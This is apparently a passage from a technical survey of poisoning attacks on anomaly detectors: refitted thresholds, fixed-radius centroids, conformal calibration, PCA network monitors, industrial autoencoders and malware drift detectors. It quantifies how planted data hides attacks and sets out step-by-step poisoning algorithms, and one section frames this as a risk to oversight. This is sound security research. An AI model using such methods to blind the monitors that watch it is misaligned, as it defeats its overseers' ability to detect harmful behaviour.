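| 5% | 4.24 | 60% |
| 7.5% | 6.00 | 98% |
| 10% or more | No limit | Approaches 100% |

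An attacker who wants to let through a particular event with score s can rearrange the formula to find the planted share needed, which is (1 − k²/s²)/(1 + k²). For k = 3, that is 4.4 per cent for a score of 4, 6.4 per cent for a score of 5 and 9.1 per cent for a score of 10. So a small increase in the share removes most of the protection that a very high score seems to offer.

How fast the threshold moves depends on how much of the window each refit replaces. If each refit replaces the whole window, an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data moves the threshold to 3.67 in one refit and 4.11 in three, close to its final value of 4.24. At 10 per cent the threshold never settles, but it rises more slowly with each refit and reaches 7.3 after five. At 15 per cent the growth becomes exponential, and each refit eventually raises the threshold by about 22 per cent. Refits that replace only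 part of the window take longer to reach the same thresholds.

The limit disappears when the planted share exceeds 1/(1 + k²), which is 20 per cent for k = 2, 10 per cent for k = 3 and 5.9 per cent for k = 4. By Cantelli's inequality, at most this share of scores can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. If an attacker plants a larger share at a single value, however extreme, the refitted threshold must therefore land above that value.

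Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, met the same limit without any attacker. They compared how busy each disk was with the other disks in its group of 14, using data from more than 8,000 backup systems. The z-scores, meaning distances from the group's mean in standard deviations, stopped abruptly at 3.474. The team that supplied the data put this down to physical constraints, but the cause was arithmetic. If m of n points are outliers, none of them can have a z-score above

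√((n − 1)(n − m)/(nm)).

For one outlier among 14 this gives 3.474. For two it gives 2.36, so a threshold of 3 would miss two badly failing disks in the same group. For 100 outliers among 1,000 points it gives 2.998, which agrees with the 10 per cent limit above.

Statisticians call this masking, because the outliers widen the spread that the detector uses to judge them. The effect weakens in a larger sample if the number of outliers stays the same. By the formula, a sample that may contain five outliers needs at least 86 points before all five could reach a z-score of 4. (Chamness and Traylor give 55 for this example, which does not satisfy their own formula.) A larger window does not help against an attacker whose planted data grow in proportion to it. Median-based thresholds are a common remedy, consistent with the advice in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) to fit the majority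 of the data first and then look for points that deviate from it.

The figures in the table ignore the effect of leaving harmless events out of the refit when the detector flags them. This effect is small for normally distributed scores, where it lowers the threshold from 3 to about 2.97 when there is no attack, but it would be larger for scores with a heavier tail. The figures also assume that the attacker knows the current threshold and can hit it precisely. Planted scores that scatter well below the threshold would move it less.

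Including flagged events in this refit would be much worse than leaving them out. In a window of 10,000 scores, a single planted score of 1,000 would raise the threshold from 3 to about 30 and trigger only one alarm.

Most of the threshold's movement comes from refitting the standard deviation. If the operator refits only the mean and keeps the threshold fixed at 3 above it, an attacker with a 5 per cent share moves the threshold to 3.16 instead of 4.24, and the miss rate settles at 20 per cent instead of 60. This setup is a one-dimensional version of the centroid detector, whose centre follows the data while its radius stays fixed.

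### A fixed radius around a moving centre

Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can move the centre of the ball within which a detector accepts data points. They measure the displacement, in units of the ball's radius, along the line from the starting centre to the target, which is the event the attacker wants the detector to accept. They prove that the best point to plant lies on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the target. Each accepted point moves the centre, and the ball with it, closer to the target until the target is inside the ball.

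The cost depends on how much the detector remembers. Suppose that it starts with n points and the attacker supplies all the new data. If it keeps every point it has ever accepted, the first planted point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(n + 2), and so on. The displacement after i planted points is therefore at most

ln(1 + i/n),

a result that Nelson and Joseph had already reached in 2006. If the detector keeps only n points and each new one replaces a copy of the current average, every planted point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, and the displacement is simply i/n.

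| Displacement, for n = 1,000 | Planted points needed, unlimited memory | Planted points needed, window of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

If a detector learns from all its past data, an attacker needs an extremely large amount of planted data to move the threshold far, but the detector also can't follow drift. Limiting it to a window of recent data lets it follow drift, but the amount of planted data needed then grows only in proportion to the distance the threshold moves. A larger window slows both the attacker and the detector's adaptation to drift.

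The choice of which old point to drop offers little protection. Dropping a random point gives the same displacement on average, and dropping the oldest is about as easy to exploit. Kloft and Laskov expected dropping the point nearest to the new one to work better, since it keeps the window varied. In their simulation, with 100 starting points and 500 planted ones, the displacement still grew linearly, and more steeply with more features. With few features, the rule was about as secure as unlimited memory over that range. With 100 features, where even the nearest old point lies far from the new one, the attack progressed faster than it did against the rule that drops an average.

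Kloft and Laskov repeated the attack on the nearest-point rule with real web traffic and a window of 250 requests. An attacker who supplied all the new data had to overwrite 2 to 35 per cent of the window before the detector accepted an exploit, which is an input that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code. The attack progressed about half as fast as i/n. One reason is that a planted point has to be a valid web request, and finding the request that best matches an ideal point is computationally intractable. They approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests. The resulting requests are longer and therefore more conspicuous, although an attacker can hide the extra content in a part that the server ignores.

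#### When the attacker supplies only a share of the data

Few attackers supply all the data. Kloft and Laskov's more useful result assumes that each new point comes from the attacker with probability v and is otherwise an ordinary harmless point. Harmless points are centred on the starting position, so they pull the centre back, and the pull grows with the displacement D. The attacker's push stays constant, because the edge of the ball is always one radius away. The two balance when

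v × 1 = (1 − v) × D,

which gives a displacement of v/(1 − v). The expected displacement never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. A 5 per cent share buys 0.053 radii, 10 per cent buys 0.11, 20 per cent buys 0.25, and an attacker needs half of all the data to move the centre by a full radius. Kloft and Laskov simulated half a million updates with a 5 per cent share and a window of 100,000 points, and the displacement followed the predicted curve closely.

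This is a much stronger guarantee than logarithmic growth, since an attacker who needs more than v/(1 − v) fails even with unlimited time. But the limit applies to the average, and individual runs vary around it. For a window of 1,000 points and a 5 per cent share, their variance formula gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 around the expected 0.053. An attacker who can wait for a favourable run may therefore somewhat exceed the limit, though the variation shrinks in larger windows.

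#### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The balance above assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point, but as the ball moves towards the attacker's target, harmless points on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags them and leaves them out of the update, so they no longer pull the centre back. The centre then moves faster, and more harmless points fall outside the ball.

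Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to limit the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state, and in Kloft and Laskov's 2010 preprint it also stops updating for a while. With this rule the expected displacement is at most

(v + α(1 − v))/((1 − v)(1 − α)).

For a 5 per cent share and a limit of 0.5 per cent, the result is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The two formulas agree when α is zero.

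If the limit is too low, ordinary fluctuations keep updates switched off almost permanently, and if it is too high, the attack gets through. Kloft and Laskov started from a detector that flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, attacked it with different shares of planted data, and recorded the highest false alarm rate over 10,000 updates. They set the limit at 0.5 per cent on this basis. They also suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, and only then updating the detector.

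The experiment measured false alarms on 500 requests known to be harmless. An operator without such a set has to use the total number of alarms as a substitute. That may be good enough, since the planted points raise no alarms and real exploits are rare, but it also lets an attacker stop updates by sending junk requests that trigger enough alarms to exceed the limit. The detector's baseline would then no longer follow drift.

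#### The test on web traffic

To see how the limits apply to real exploits, Kloft and Laskov recorded web requests for ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and sampled 2,950 of them as harmless data. For harmful data, they launched 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, which gave them 69 examples. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences in it. They calculated its centre from 1,000 harmless requests and set its radius to give a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

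All 20 exploits lay just outside the ball, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii from its edge. Setting v/(1 − v) equal to each distance and solving for v gives the exploit's critical share, the smallest share of planted data that could bring it inside. The critical shares ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent, with five below 10 per cent and the other fifteen at 13 per cent or more.

They then simulated the attack for the farthest and nearest exploits. The farthest, aimed at Microsoft's IIS web server, had a predicted critical share of 15.2 per cent. The attack on the detector failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16 per cent. For the nearest exploit, with a predicted share of 5.5 per cent, it failed at 4.5 per cent and succeeded at 6 per cent. (The article's text prints the failing share as 0.45, but its plot shows 0.045.) These predictions use the simpler formula, which omits the false alarm limit.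 With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the fuller formula gives the farthest exploit a critical share of about 14.8 per cent, which also fits the simulation.

How hard it is to plant 15 per cent of the data depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov say that generating such a share on a highly visible site would probably be very expensive. On a small internal server, it could take only a few requests a minute. They also say that relying on the attacker's share being limited is a passive defence and isn't sufficient.

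#### What the limit takes for granted

The simulation agrees impressively well with the prediction, but this tests the mathematics more than the assumptions. Kloft and Laskov drew their harmless traffic repeatedly from the same pool, so it could not drift. The proof also rules out drift, by assuming that harmless points always come from one distribution centred on the starting position.

If harmless data drift towards the attacker's target, the drift adds to the shift caused by planted data. A drift of 0.1 radii plus a 5 per cent share of planted data moves the centre by about 0.153 radii. With the same drift, the farthest exploit in the test would need a share of only 7.3 per cent instead of 15.2. An attacker who can wait for a helpful drift, or who notices one under way, has a much easier task than the published critical shares suggest. This calculation extends the article's balance equation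 and isn't in the article itself.

The proof also assumes that the attacker's share of traffic is known and constant. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 requests an hour to a site that receives 19,000 harmless ones an hour during the day and 3,000 at night. The attacker's share is 5 per cent by day and 25 per cent by night, so the limit on displacement rises from 0.053 to 0.33 radii. If the night's traffic is enough to refill the window, every exploit in the test could pass before morning, even though the attacker's average share over the whole day would be well below 25 per cent.

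Other assumptions matter less. The version with a false alarm limit assumes that harmless data is symmetrical along the direction of attack. This can fail when the detector uses a kernel function, although Kloft and Laskov say that the limits remained accurate in their experiments. They also assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge and can create any point, which overstates the danger. The fixed radius is essential, however. If the operator also refits the radius from the data, the threshold again has no upper limit once the attacker's share is large enough.

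### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate. It works with any anomaly score, however complicated the model behind it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that operators normally discover a threshold's false alarm rate only after they deploy the detector. Conformal calibration lets them choose the rate beforehand.

The method needs a reference set of n harmless events that played no part in training the model. For each new event, the detector computes

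p = (1 + the number of reference scores at least as high as the new score)/(n + 1)

and flags the event if p is no larger than the chosen rate α. With 999 reference events and α = 1 per cent, it flags an event when at most nine reference scores equal or exceed its score.

If the new event is harmless and exchangeable with the reference events, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags only the top ten ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent. Ties can only lower it. This holds for any distribution of scores. The guarantee applies to the average over possible reference sets, so the rate for a particular set may be slightly higher or lower.

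This is a percentile threshold with a small correction. Its guarantee holds only if the reference events are harmless and resemble future events, and in practice people often assume that they are and do. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), for example, sets its threshold from periods "assumed to be normal". With readings every ten seconds, the expected rate is about one false alarm every three hours.

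A small difference between the reference data and the new data can raise the false-alarm rate well above its target. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) calibrated a detector on simulated particle collisions from one range of energies and tested it on background events from a neighbouring range. The average score differed only slightly, 0.283 against 0.292, but the detector flagged 8.7 per cent of background events instead of the intended 5 per cent. Increasing the reference set from 100 events to 380,000 did not help, because the error came from the difference between the ranges. Reweighting the reference events brought the rate back to 5 per cent, but it also roughly doubled the typical p-value of real signals, which made them harder to detect.

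#### Stray outliers in the reference set

A reference set collected from live data will probably contain some harmful events that nobody noticed. According to recent work, these events usually strengthen the guarantee rather than break it.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that the false alarm rate stays at or below α as long as the outliers in the reference set tend to score higher than the harmless events. High-scoring outliers raise the number of reference scores that a new event has to exceed. If all the outliers score above the threshold, the paper's limit on the false alarm rate is almost the same as (a − v)/(1 − v), the formula for a poisoned percentile.

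The experiments used six sets of images, with photographs from one collection as normal data and images from another as outliers. The target false alarm rate was 1 per cent. The last column compares the number of outliers the detector caught with the number it would have caught using a clean reference set.

| Outliers in the reference set | False alarm rate | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14% |
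| 3% | 0.5% | 35% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 49% |

The model's training data contained the same share of outliers in both cases, so the losses come from the reference set alone.

Deleting the highest scores from the reference set without checking them causes the opposite error. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top scores as there were outliers, they also removed harmless events, and false alarms rose to 1.7, 2.7 and 3.6 per cent at the three levels of contamination. This is the same sinking threshold described earlier, here after a single round. Having people label the 50 highest scores and deleting only the real outliers recovered nearly all the lost detections at 3 per cent contamination and kept false alarms at 1 per cent. Labelling 50 random events and using only the harmless ones as the reference set detected nothing, because with so few reference events p can never fall to 1 per cent.

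Araz and Spannowsky found the same pattern in artificial data. With a target false alarm rate of 5 per cent and 5 per cent contamination, the actual rate was about 0.9 per cent. They say the method "fails safe".

#### Why this is unsafe for oversight

The description is right for a physicist, because the serious error in their field is to announce a particle that doesn't exist, and a contaminated reference set makes that less likely. For someone who uses a detector to catch intrusions or other harmful behaviour, the serious error is a miss. The guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate, and contamination raises it.

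In an extreme case, the target false alarm rate is 1 per cent and an attacker has planted 100 of the 10,000 events in the reference set, all with scores higher than any real event could reach. Every new event then has at least 100 reference scores above it, so p is always greater than 1 per cent and the detector never raises an alarm. It still satisfies the guarantee, because its false alarm rate is zero.

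Less extreme cases are harder to recognise, since a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent looks better than the 1 per cent the operator asked for. A rate well below its target is a reason to examine the reference set. Contamination can also happen without an attacker if harmful behaviour was already common during the reference period.

#### When the attacker chooses the contamination

The false-alarm guarantee can fail as well. Both proofs assume that contaminating events score higher than harmless ones, and both papers say that this may not hold if the contamination is adversarial. An attacker who wants more false alarms can plant events with very low scores in the reference set, which lowers the threshold and raises the false-alarm rate to α/(1 − v). This attack is weak, since planting 10 per cent of the reference set raises a 1 per cent rate to only 1.1 per cent.

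An attacker can do more damage by changing existing reference events or by poisoning the data that train the model. In a reference set of 1,000 events, each of the highest harmless scores that the attacker changes to a low one adds about 0.1 percentage points to the false alarm rate. Poisoned training data can distort the scores so that harmful events no longer score high. Araz and Spannowsky name contaminated training as a case where their proof does not hold.

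The direction of the contamination determines which type of error increases. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) shows this for a related method that picks promising candidates from a list. Noise added to the calibration data severely reduced detection power when it shifted the values one way, and produced far too many false discoveries when it shifted them the other way. Noise that averaged zero still reduced power by more than 20 per cent.

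Conformal prediction uses the same calibration step to produce a set of likely labels for an image or document. Work on poisoning in this setting assumes the attacker can alter only a limited amount of data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) assumes an attacker can alter up to k calibration examples, finds how far that could move the threshold, and enlarges the label sets to compensate. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) sets separate limits for training and calibration data, and distinguishes attacks that remove labels from a set from attacks that add them. Like Kloft and Laskov's limit, these guarantees hold only if the defender has correctly judged how much data the attacker can influence.

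## Poisoning experiments on network, industrial and malware detectors

Kloft and Laskov could prove how far an attacker can move their detector because it has a simple shape, a ball of fixed radius around an average. Many detectors have more complicated baselines, and researchers have attacked these detectors to measure their weaknesses.

### Noise traffic on a backbone network

A backbone network carries internet traffic between a few large sites. Traffic from one site to another crosses several links, so the volumes on those links tend to rise and fall together. A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) learns these shared patterns and looks for surges that break them, such as a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. It works as follows:

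1. Record the volume on every link at regular intervals for a week.
2. Find the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and the first few stand for normal traffic.
3. Subtract from each new measurement the part that the main components explain. The size of what is left, called the residual, is the anomaly score.
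4. Raise an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much normal traffic varies outside the main components.

An attacker can tilt the components by adding noise traffic, known as chaff. In an invented example, a network has two links, A and B. Normal traffic has a standard deviation of 3 along the diagonal where both links change equally, and 1 across it. The detector keeps the diagonal as its only component and sets the residual threshold at 3. A flood that adds 6 units to link A alone leaves a residual of 6 × sin 45° ≈ 4.2, so the detector flags it.

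Now the attacker spends the week before the flood adding random chaff with a standard deviation of 2 to link A. This turns the main component towards A, reducing the angle between them from 45 to about 32 degrees. The same flood then leaves a residual of only 3.2. The chaff also widens the spread of ordinary residuals, so the refitted threshold rises to 4.8 and the flood goes undetected. If the operator had kept the threshold at 3, the detector would still have narrowly caught the flood.

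Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested poisoning attacks on a PCA-based detector in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. Each week of data had 2,016 measurements for each of 54 links, and the detector kept four principal components. The attacker controls one site, adds junk traffic (chaff) along one route for a week, and floods that route the next week.

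They compared two kinds of chaff. The simpler kind adds either nothing or a fixed amount at each interval, at random. The other adds more when the site's own traffic is above average, which requires the attacker to monitor that traffic. This kind worked better. On clean data the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. A week of chaff that raised the volume on the poisoned links by an average of 4 per cent doubled that rate, and a 10 per cent increase raised it to 24 per cent, so the detector still caught most floods.

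Slow poisoning was more effective. An attacker who increased the volume by 5 per cent a week for three weeks had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection. The weekly increases compound to about 16 per cent more traffic than at the start, though none is large. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 follow-up, reports that slow poisoning greatly reduces the chaff needed and only moderately lengthens the attack.

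Keeping more components did not protect the detector, probably because one of the extra components can align with strong chaff. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead proposed changing how the detector chooses its components and sets its threshold. Ordinary PCA chooses components that capture the most variance, and because variance is calculated from squared deviations, a few large bursts of chaff can outweigh many ordinary intervals. Robust methods use a measure of spread that a minority of extreme values can hardly affect. The threshold has to be protected separately because chaff moves it too, as in the two-link example.

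*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later book chapter on the same attack and defence, reports that the robust detector resisted the poisoning and kept a significantly lower false alarm rate than ordinary PCA when poisoned. An attacker who knew of the robust method could design chaff against it, and resistance to the original chaff does not show how well the detector would resist the new chaff.

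In 2009, another group of researchers used slow poisoning to attack network coordinate systems. These systems give every computer in a network a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two computers on the map predicts how long messages between them take. A popular file-sharing program used one. Earlier attackers had reported false positions, and defenders had responded by discarding outliers. The new attack, called Frog-Boiling, got past those filters and disrupted the map more than the older attacks had. The researchers concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such a system.

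### False sensor readings in industrial plants

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) were much more optimistic about detectors that watch physical processes. They attacked an autoencoder that uses its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The operator retrains it periodically on recent readings that raised no alarm.

Their attacker has taken over a sensor and wants to send false readings, such as reporting that a tank is nearly empty so that the controller overfills it. The attacker knows everything about the neural network, including its weights and retraining schedule. However, the controller and the detector receive the same readings, so the attacker cannot send false readings to one and true readings to the other.

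Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms for generating the planted readings. The simpler one, interpolation, moves from normal readings towards the planned attack:

1. Start from readings that the detector accepts and move them halfway towards the attack.
2. If the detector would flag the result, try a smaller step.
3. If it would not, plant the readings, let the detector retrain, and take the next step from there.
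4. Stop when the detector no longer flags the attack itself, or when the steps have become negligible.

The second algorithm, back-gradient optimisation, calculates which small change to the planted readings would most reduce the detector's error on the attack after retraining. Planted readings affect that error only through the network's weights, which change many times during training. The algorithm therefore runs the training backwards, one update at a time, and tracks how the weights depended on the planted data. With overlapping windows of readings, each round took about 67 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for interpolation.

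#### Why large attacks set off alarms

Both algorithms must meet two conditions. The planted readings must score below the threshold, or the operator will not train on them, and the retrained detector must still accept genuine normal readings. A large attack requires a large change in the network. Large steps push the planted readings above the threshold, but many small steps can fit the network so closely to the false pattern that it reconstructs genuine readings badly and raises false alarms. When this happened, the algorithms added clean data to undo some of the damage, which also reversed some of the attacker's progress.

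Overlapping windows make the attacker's task even harder. Each reading appears in several windows. The detector sometimes uses it to reconstruct other readings and sometimes reconstructs it from them, so a false value has to be consistent with all the readings around it.

Interpolation could hide a change of up to 0.4 on an artificial wave swinging between −1 and 1, with a detection threshold of 0.2. Hiding a change that large took more planted sequences than the original training set contained. When the detector used short overlapping windows, neither algorithm could hide any significant change that pushed the wave above its normal peak.

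Kravchik and Shabtai then used SWaT, a dataset from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. It covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, recorded every second. They chose ten attacks that falsify sensor readings. For six of them, the algorithms found no usable poison even after the researchers shrank the attack. Three others succeeded only at a reduced size, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped all three. The tenth already scored below the threshold, so it needed no poison. When they halved the threshold to 0.1, poisoning failed for that attack too. They concluded that attackers cannot easily manipulate detectors of this kind.

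#### The 2022 results

A larger study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), undercut that conclusion. It repeated seven of the SWaT attacks with the same two algorithms. The attacker controlled one sensor, and the detector modelled three or four signals. The table compares the studies. Its last two columns give the number of planted sequences that interpolation needed for detectors that examine 2 or 30 readings at a time.

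| False tank level | Poisoning in 2020 | Planted in 2022, window of 2 | Planted in 2022, window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeps up (attack 3) | Failed | 1 | 8 |
| Rises to a dangerously high value (7) | Failed | 1 | 15 |
| Creeps down (16) | Reduced size only | 3 | Failed |
| Drops below the low mark (31) | Failed at a threshold of 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| Jumps to a dangerously high value (32) | Failed | 1 | 5 |
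| Jumps above the high mark (33) | Reduced size only | 2 | 19 |
| Drops to a dangerously low value (36) | Reduced size only | 1 | 32 |

It is hard to say which change of method made the difference. A likely reason is that the 2020 study used recorded attacks, some of which went far outside the range of the training data, without knowing what the sensors would have shown had there been no attack, whereas the 2022 study applied similar changes to normal recordings. The researchers also scaled the data differently and gave the network a different output layer. Window length cannot explain the difference, since the 2020 detector used windows of two readings, which were usually the easiest to poison in 2022.

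In tests on artificial waves, Kravchik and colleagues observed that the algorithms, given unlimited time, could make the detector accept any attack within its output range. They capped the attacks at 300 rounds, partly because ordinary drift would wear away the effect of a very long campaign. Some of the failures were therefore due to this limit. Interpolation also succeeded on attacks from two other water datasets, except against the longest window in one of them.

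Longer windows generally raised the number of planted sequences an attacker needed and reduced accuracy only slightly. A stricter threshold also helped, and the default of 0.2 was much looser than necessary, since the detector could run at 0.05 on the whole SWaT dataset without false alarms. In a test on an artificial wave, one attack needed 62 planted sequences when two detectors with windows of 2 and 22 readings ran together, compared with 8 and 5 when they ran separately.

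#### A plant that reacts

A real controller responds to poisoned readings, an effect that experiments on recorded data miss. A false reading changes valve and pump settings, which changes other sensors' readings and may expose the attacker or shut the plant down too early. Kravchik and colleagues tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

In one attack, a false flow reading makes the controller close a valve, and liquid collects in one vessel. When the false reading stops, the controller receives the true, low flow reading and opens the valve. Liquid rushes into the next vessel, which overfills and triggers a safety shutdown.

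The attacker needed two extra models, one to predict how the other sensors would respond to the planted readings and one to predict whether the plant would shut down. The attacker planted readings only while a shutdown was unlikely, then waited until one was likely before starting the attack.

Poisoning succeeded for all four attacks the researchers devised, after between 4 and 11 planted sequences. Three of the attacks raised between 73 and 276 alerts without poisoning and none after it. The fourth still raised 71 alerts, down from 349, but they came just before the shutdown, too late to help.

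This result is serious, but it depends on an attacker with exceptional resources. The models needed extensive runs of a faithful simulator, and for one attack the shutdown data covered 19,537 cases. The attacker also knew the detector perfectly. When the researchers removed some of that knowledge in tests on artificial waves, the poison worked less well. Poison designed for one training method often failed against another. Poison designed for the autoencoder did not hide an attack from a different type of network in any of 70 set-ups, although it lowered the anomaly score.

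### Eleven detectors with attacks in their training data

The Kravchik studies cover a narrow range of detectors. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared eleven on SWaT under cruder contamination. Each detector trains once, offline, on data that should contain only normal operation. The attacker, or a careless archivist, contaminates between 1 and 10 per cent of it in one of three ways:

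- Random injection adds attack records chosen at random.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise leaves out attack records and slightly distorts some of the normal ones.

The table ranks the detectors by their F1 score on clean data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. The last column shows the largest fall in F1 across all types and amounts of contamination.

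| Detector | What its anomaly score measures | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive records | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparseness compared with the 20 nearest records | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detection | Spread of the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a single record | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
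| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| PCA | Distance from the main components | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histogram-based score | Rarity of each feature's value | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from clusters of normal records | 0.75 | 39% | 0.18 |
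| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a record by random splits | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.73 | 32% | 0.13 |

Several of the detectors that did best on clean data performed much worse at the lowest level of contamination. With 1 per cent random injection, F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.40 for the local outlier factor, from 0.87 to 0.31 for angle-based detection and from 0.85 to 0.34 for nearest neighbours. The LSTM autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.44. The simple autoencoder's F1 declined gradually, reaching 0.57 at 10 per cent.

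How each detector computes its scores explains much of this. Five planted records close to an attack are enough for the nearest-neighbour detector to give the attack an ordinary score, however many normal records lie elsewhere. PCA computes its components from all the records, so a few unsystematic outliers have less influence. Each tree in the isolation forest is built from only 256 records, and at 1 per cent poisoning two or three of those would be planted.

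The isolation forest's stability is less impressive because it missed 42 per cent of anomalies even without poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the one-class SVM as the better compromise between accuracy, robustness and efficiency, but only for the settings they tested.

Random injection usually did more damage than similarity-targeted injection at low levels, probably because random records covered more kinds of attack. The "targeted" records were only close to an average and were not optimised against a particular detector. Feature noise made little difference, but the researchers tested only one small magnitude.

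The experiment's design probably exaggerates how badly the neighbour-based detectors fail. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so readings taken seconds apart in the same attack could end up in both the planted data and the test data. A planted record may therefore nearly duplicate the test record it helps to hide. An attacker preparing a new attack would have to guess more about what its records will look like.

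The test favoured every detector in another respect. After each round of contamination, the researchers used clean data with labelled attacks to choose a new threshold. This isolates the effect of poisoning on the anomaly score but prevents the attacker from moving the threshold. An operator who set the threshold at a percentile of the contaminated training scores could get much worse results, even with PCA, because planted attacks with high scores would raise the threshold.

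### Malware that has to pass two checks

Both malicious and legitimate software change over time, so a malware classifier goes out of date. Some systems add a drift detector, which sends files unlike the training data to analysts. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked the classifier and the drift detector together. Their attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file as harmless and the drift detector leaves it out of the 500 files that analysts inspect.

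The experiments used two datasets, Bodmas and the Android collection Androzoo. The 500 inspected files made up about 8 per cent of a month's files in Bodmas and 12 per cent in Androzoo. The rule therefore resembles a percentile threshold, and few operators could inspect that share of files on a busier system.

The attacker knows 10 per cent of the original training data and uses it to train stand-in models. The attacker then uses these models to search for one set of changes that makes any malicious file look harmless. The changes can add features to a file but not remove them, because removing features might break the file. For evasion, the attacker applies the changes to malware. For poisoning, the attacker first applies the same changes to harmless files and gets them into the training data, where analysts correctly label them harmless. The attacker wants the retrained models to treat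 the changes as a sign of harmless software. The results are averages over 30 runs.

#### Why more can be worse against CADE

CADE, one of the two drift detectors, uses an autoencoder to place every file in a space with few dimensions. Training pulls files of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. The training also requires the network to rebuild each file from its position, so the position has to preserve detail. If d is a file's distance from the centre of a class and m is the median distance for that class in training, the anomaly score is

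|d − m|/(b × m),

where b is a constant. CADE computes this for both classes and keeps the lower score, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class.

Larger changes helped the attacker against the classifier alone. On Bodmas, the success rate of an attacker using a stand-in classifier rose from 78 per cent at the smallest limit on the changes to 100 per cent at the largest. When CADE was used alongside the classifier, success eventually fell as the changes grew. Large changes produce combinations of features that no training file had, and CADE places such files far from the centre of the harmless class. A file can evade the classifier by falling on the harmless side of a boundary, but CADE also checks whether it lies at a typical distance from that centre.

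More poison could also reduce the attack's success. Yang and colleagues attribute this to crowding near the centre of the harmless class. The autoencoder has to keep the planted files apart to rebuild each one, and space there is limited. As their number grows, the network moves files with the attacker's changes outwards, including the altered malware.

The measured distances partly support this explanation. On Bodmas, with a small eight-dimensional autoencoder, raising the number of planted files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of altered malware from the harmless centre, from 1.15 to 2.33, when the changes were designed with a stand-in autoencoder of the same shape. When they were designed with a stand-in classifier, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. With a larger 128-dimensional autoencoder, the distance fell for all three stand-in models on Bodmas but rose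 for all three on Androzoo, whose files have far more features. So crowding seems to depend on both how much the network has to store and its capacity, and more poison does not always help the defender.

#### Why Transcendent behaves differently

Transcendent, the other drift detector, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. It converts that distance into a p-value for each class, much as conformal calibration does. It then scores the file by multiplying the p-value for the predicted class by one minus the highest p-value for any other class. Analysts inspect the files with the lowest scores.

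Transcendent therefore rates a file deep inside the harmless side of the boundary as typical, even if it is far from every real harmless file. CADE would flag such a file. Large changes designed to fool a stand-in classifier push files away from the boundary, so they worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

Attackers evaded Transcendent much more often when it used the malware classifier's internal features instead of the autoencoder's, because the classifier's training does not force the two classes far apart. With the autoencoder, adding more poison could again lower the attacker's success.

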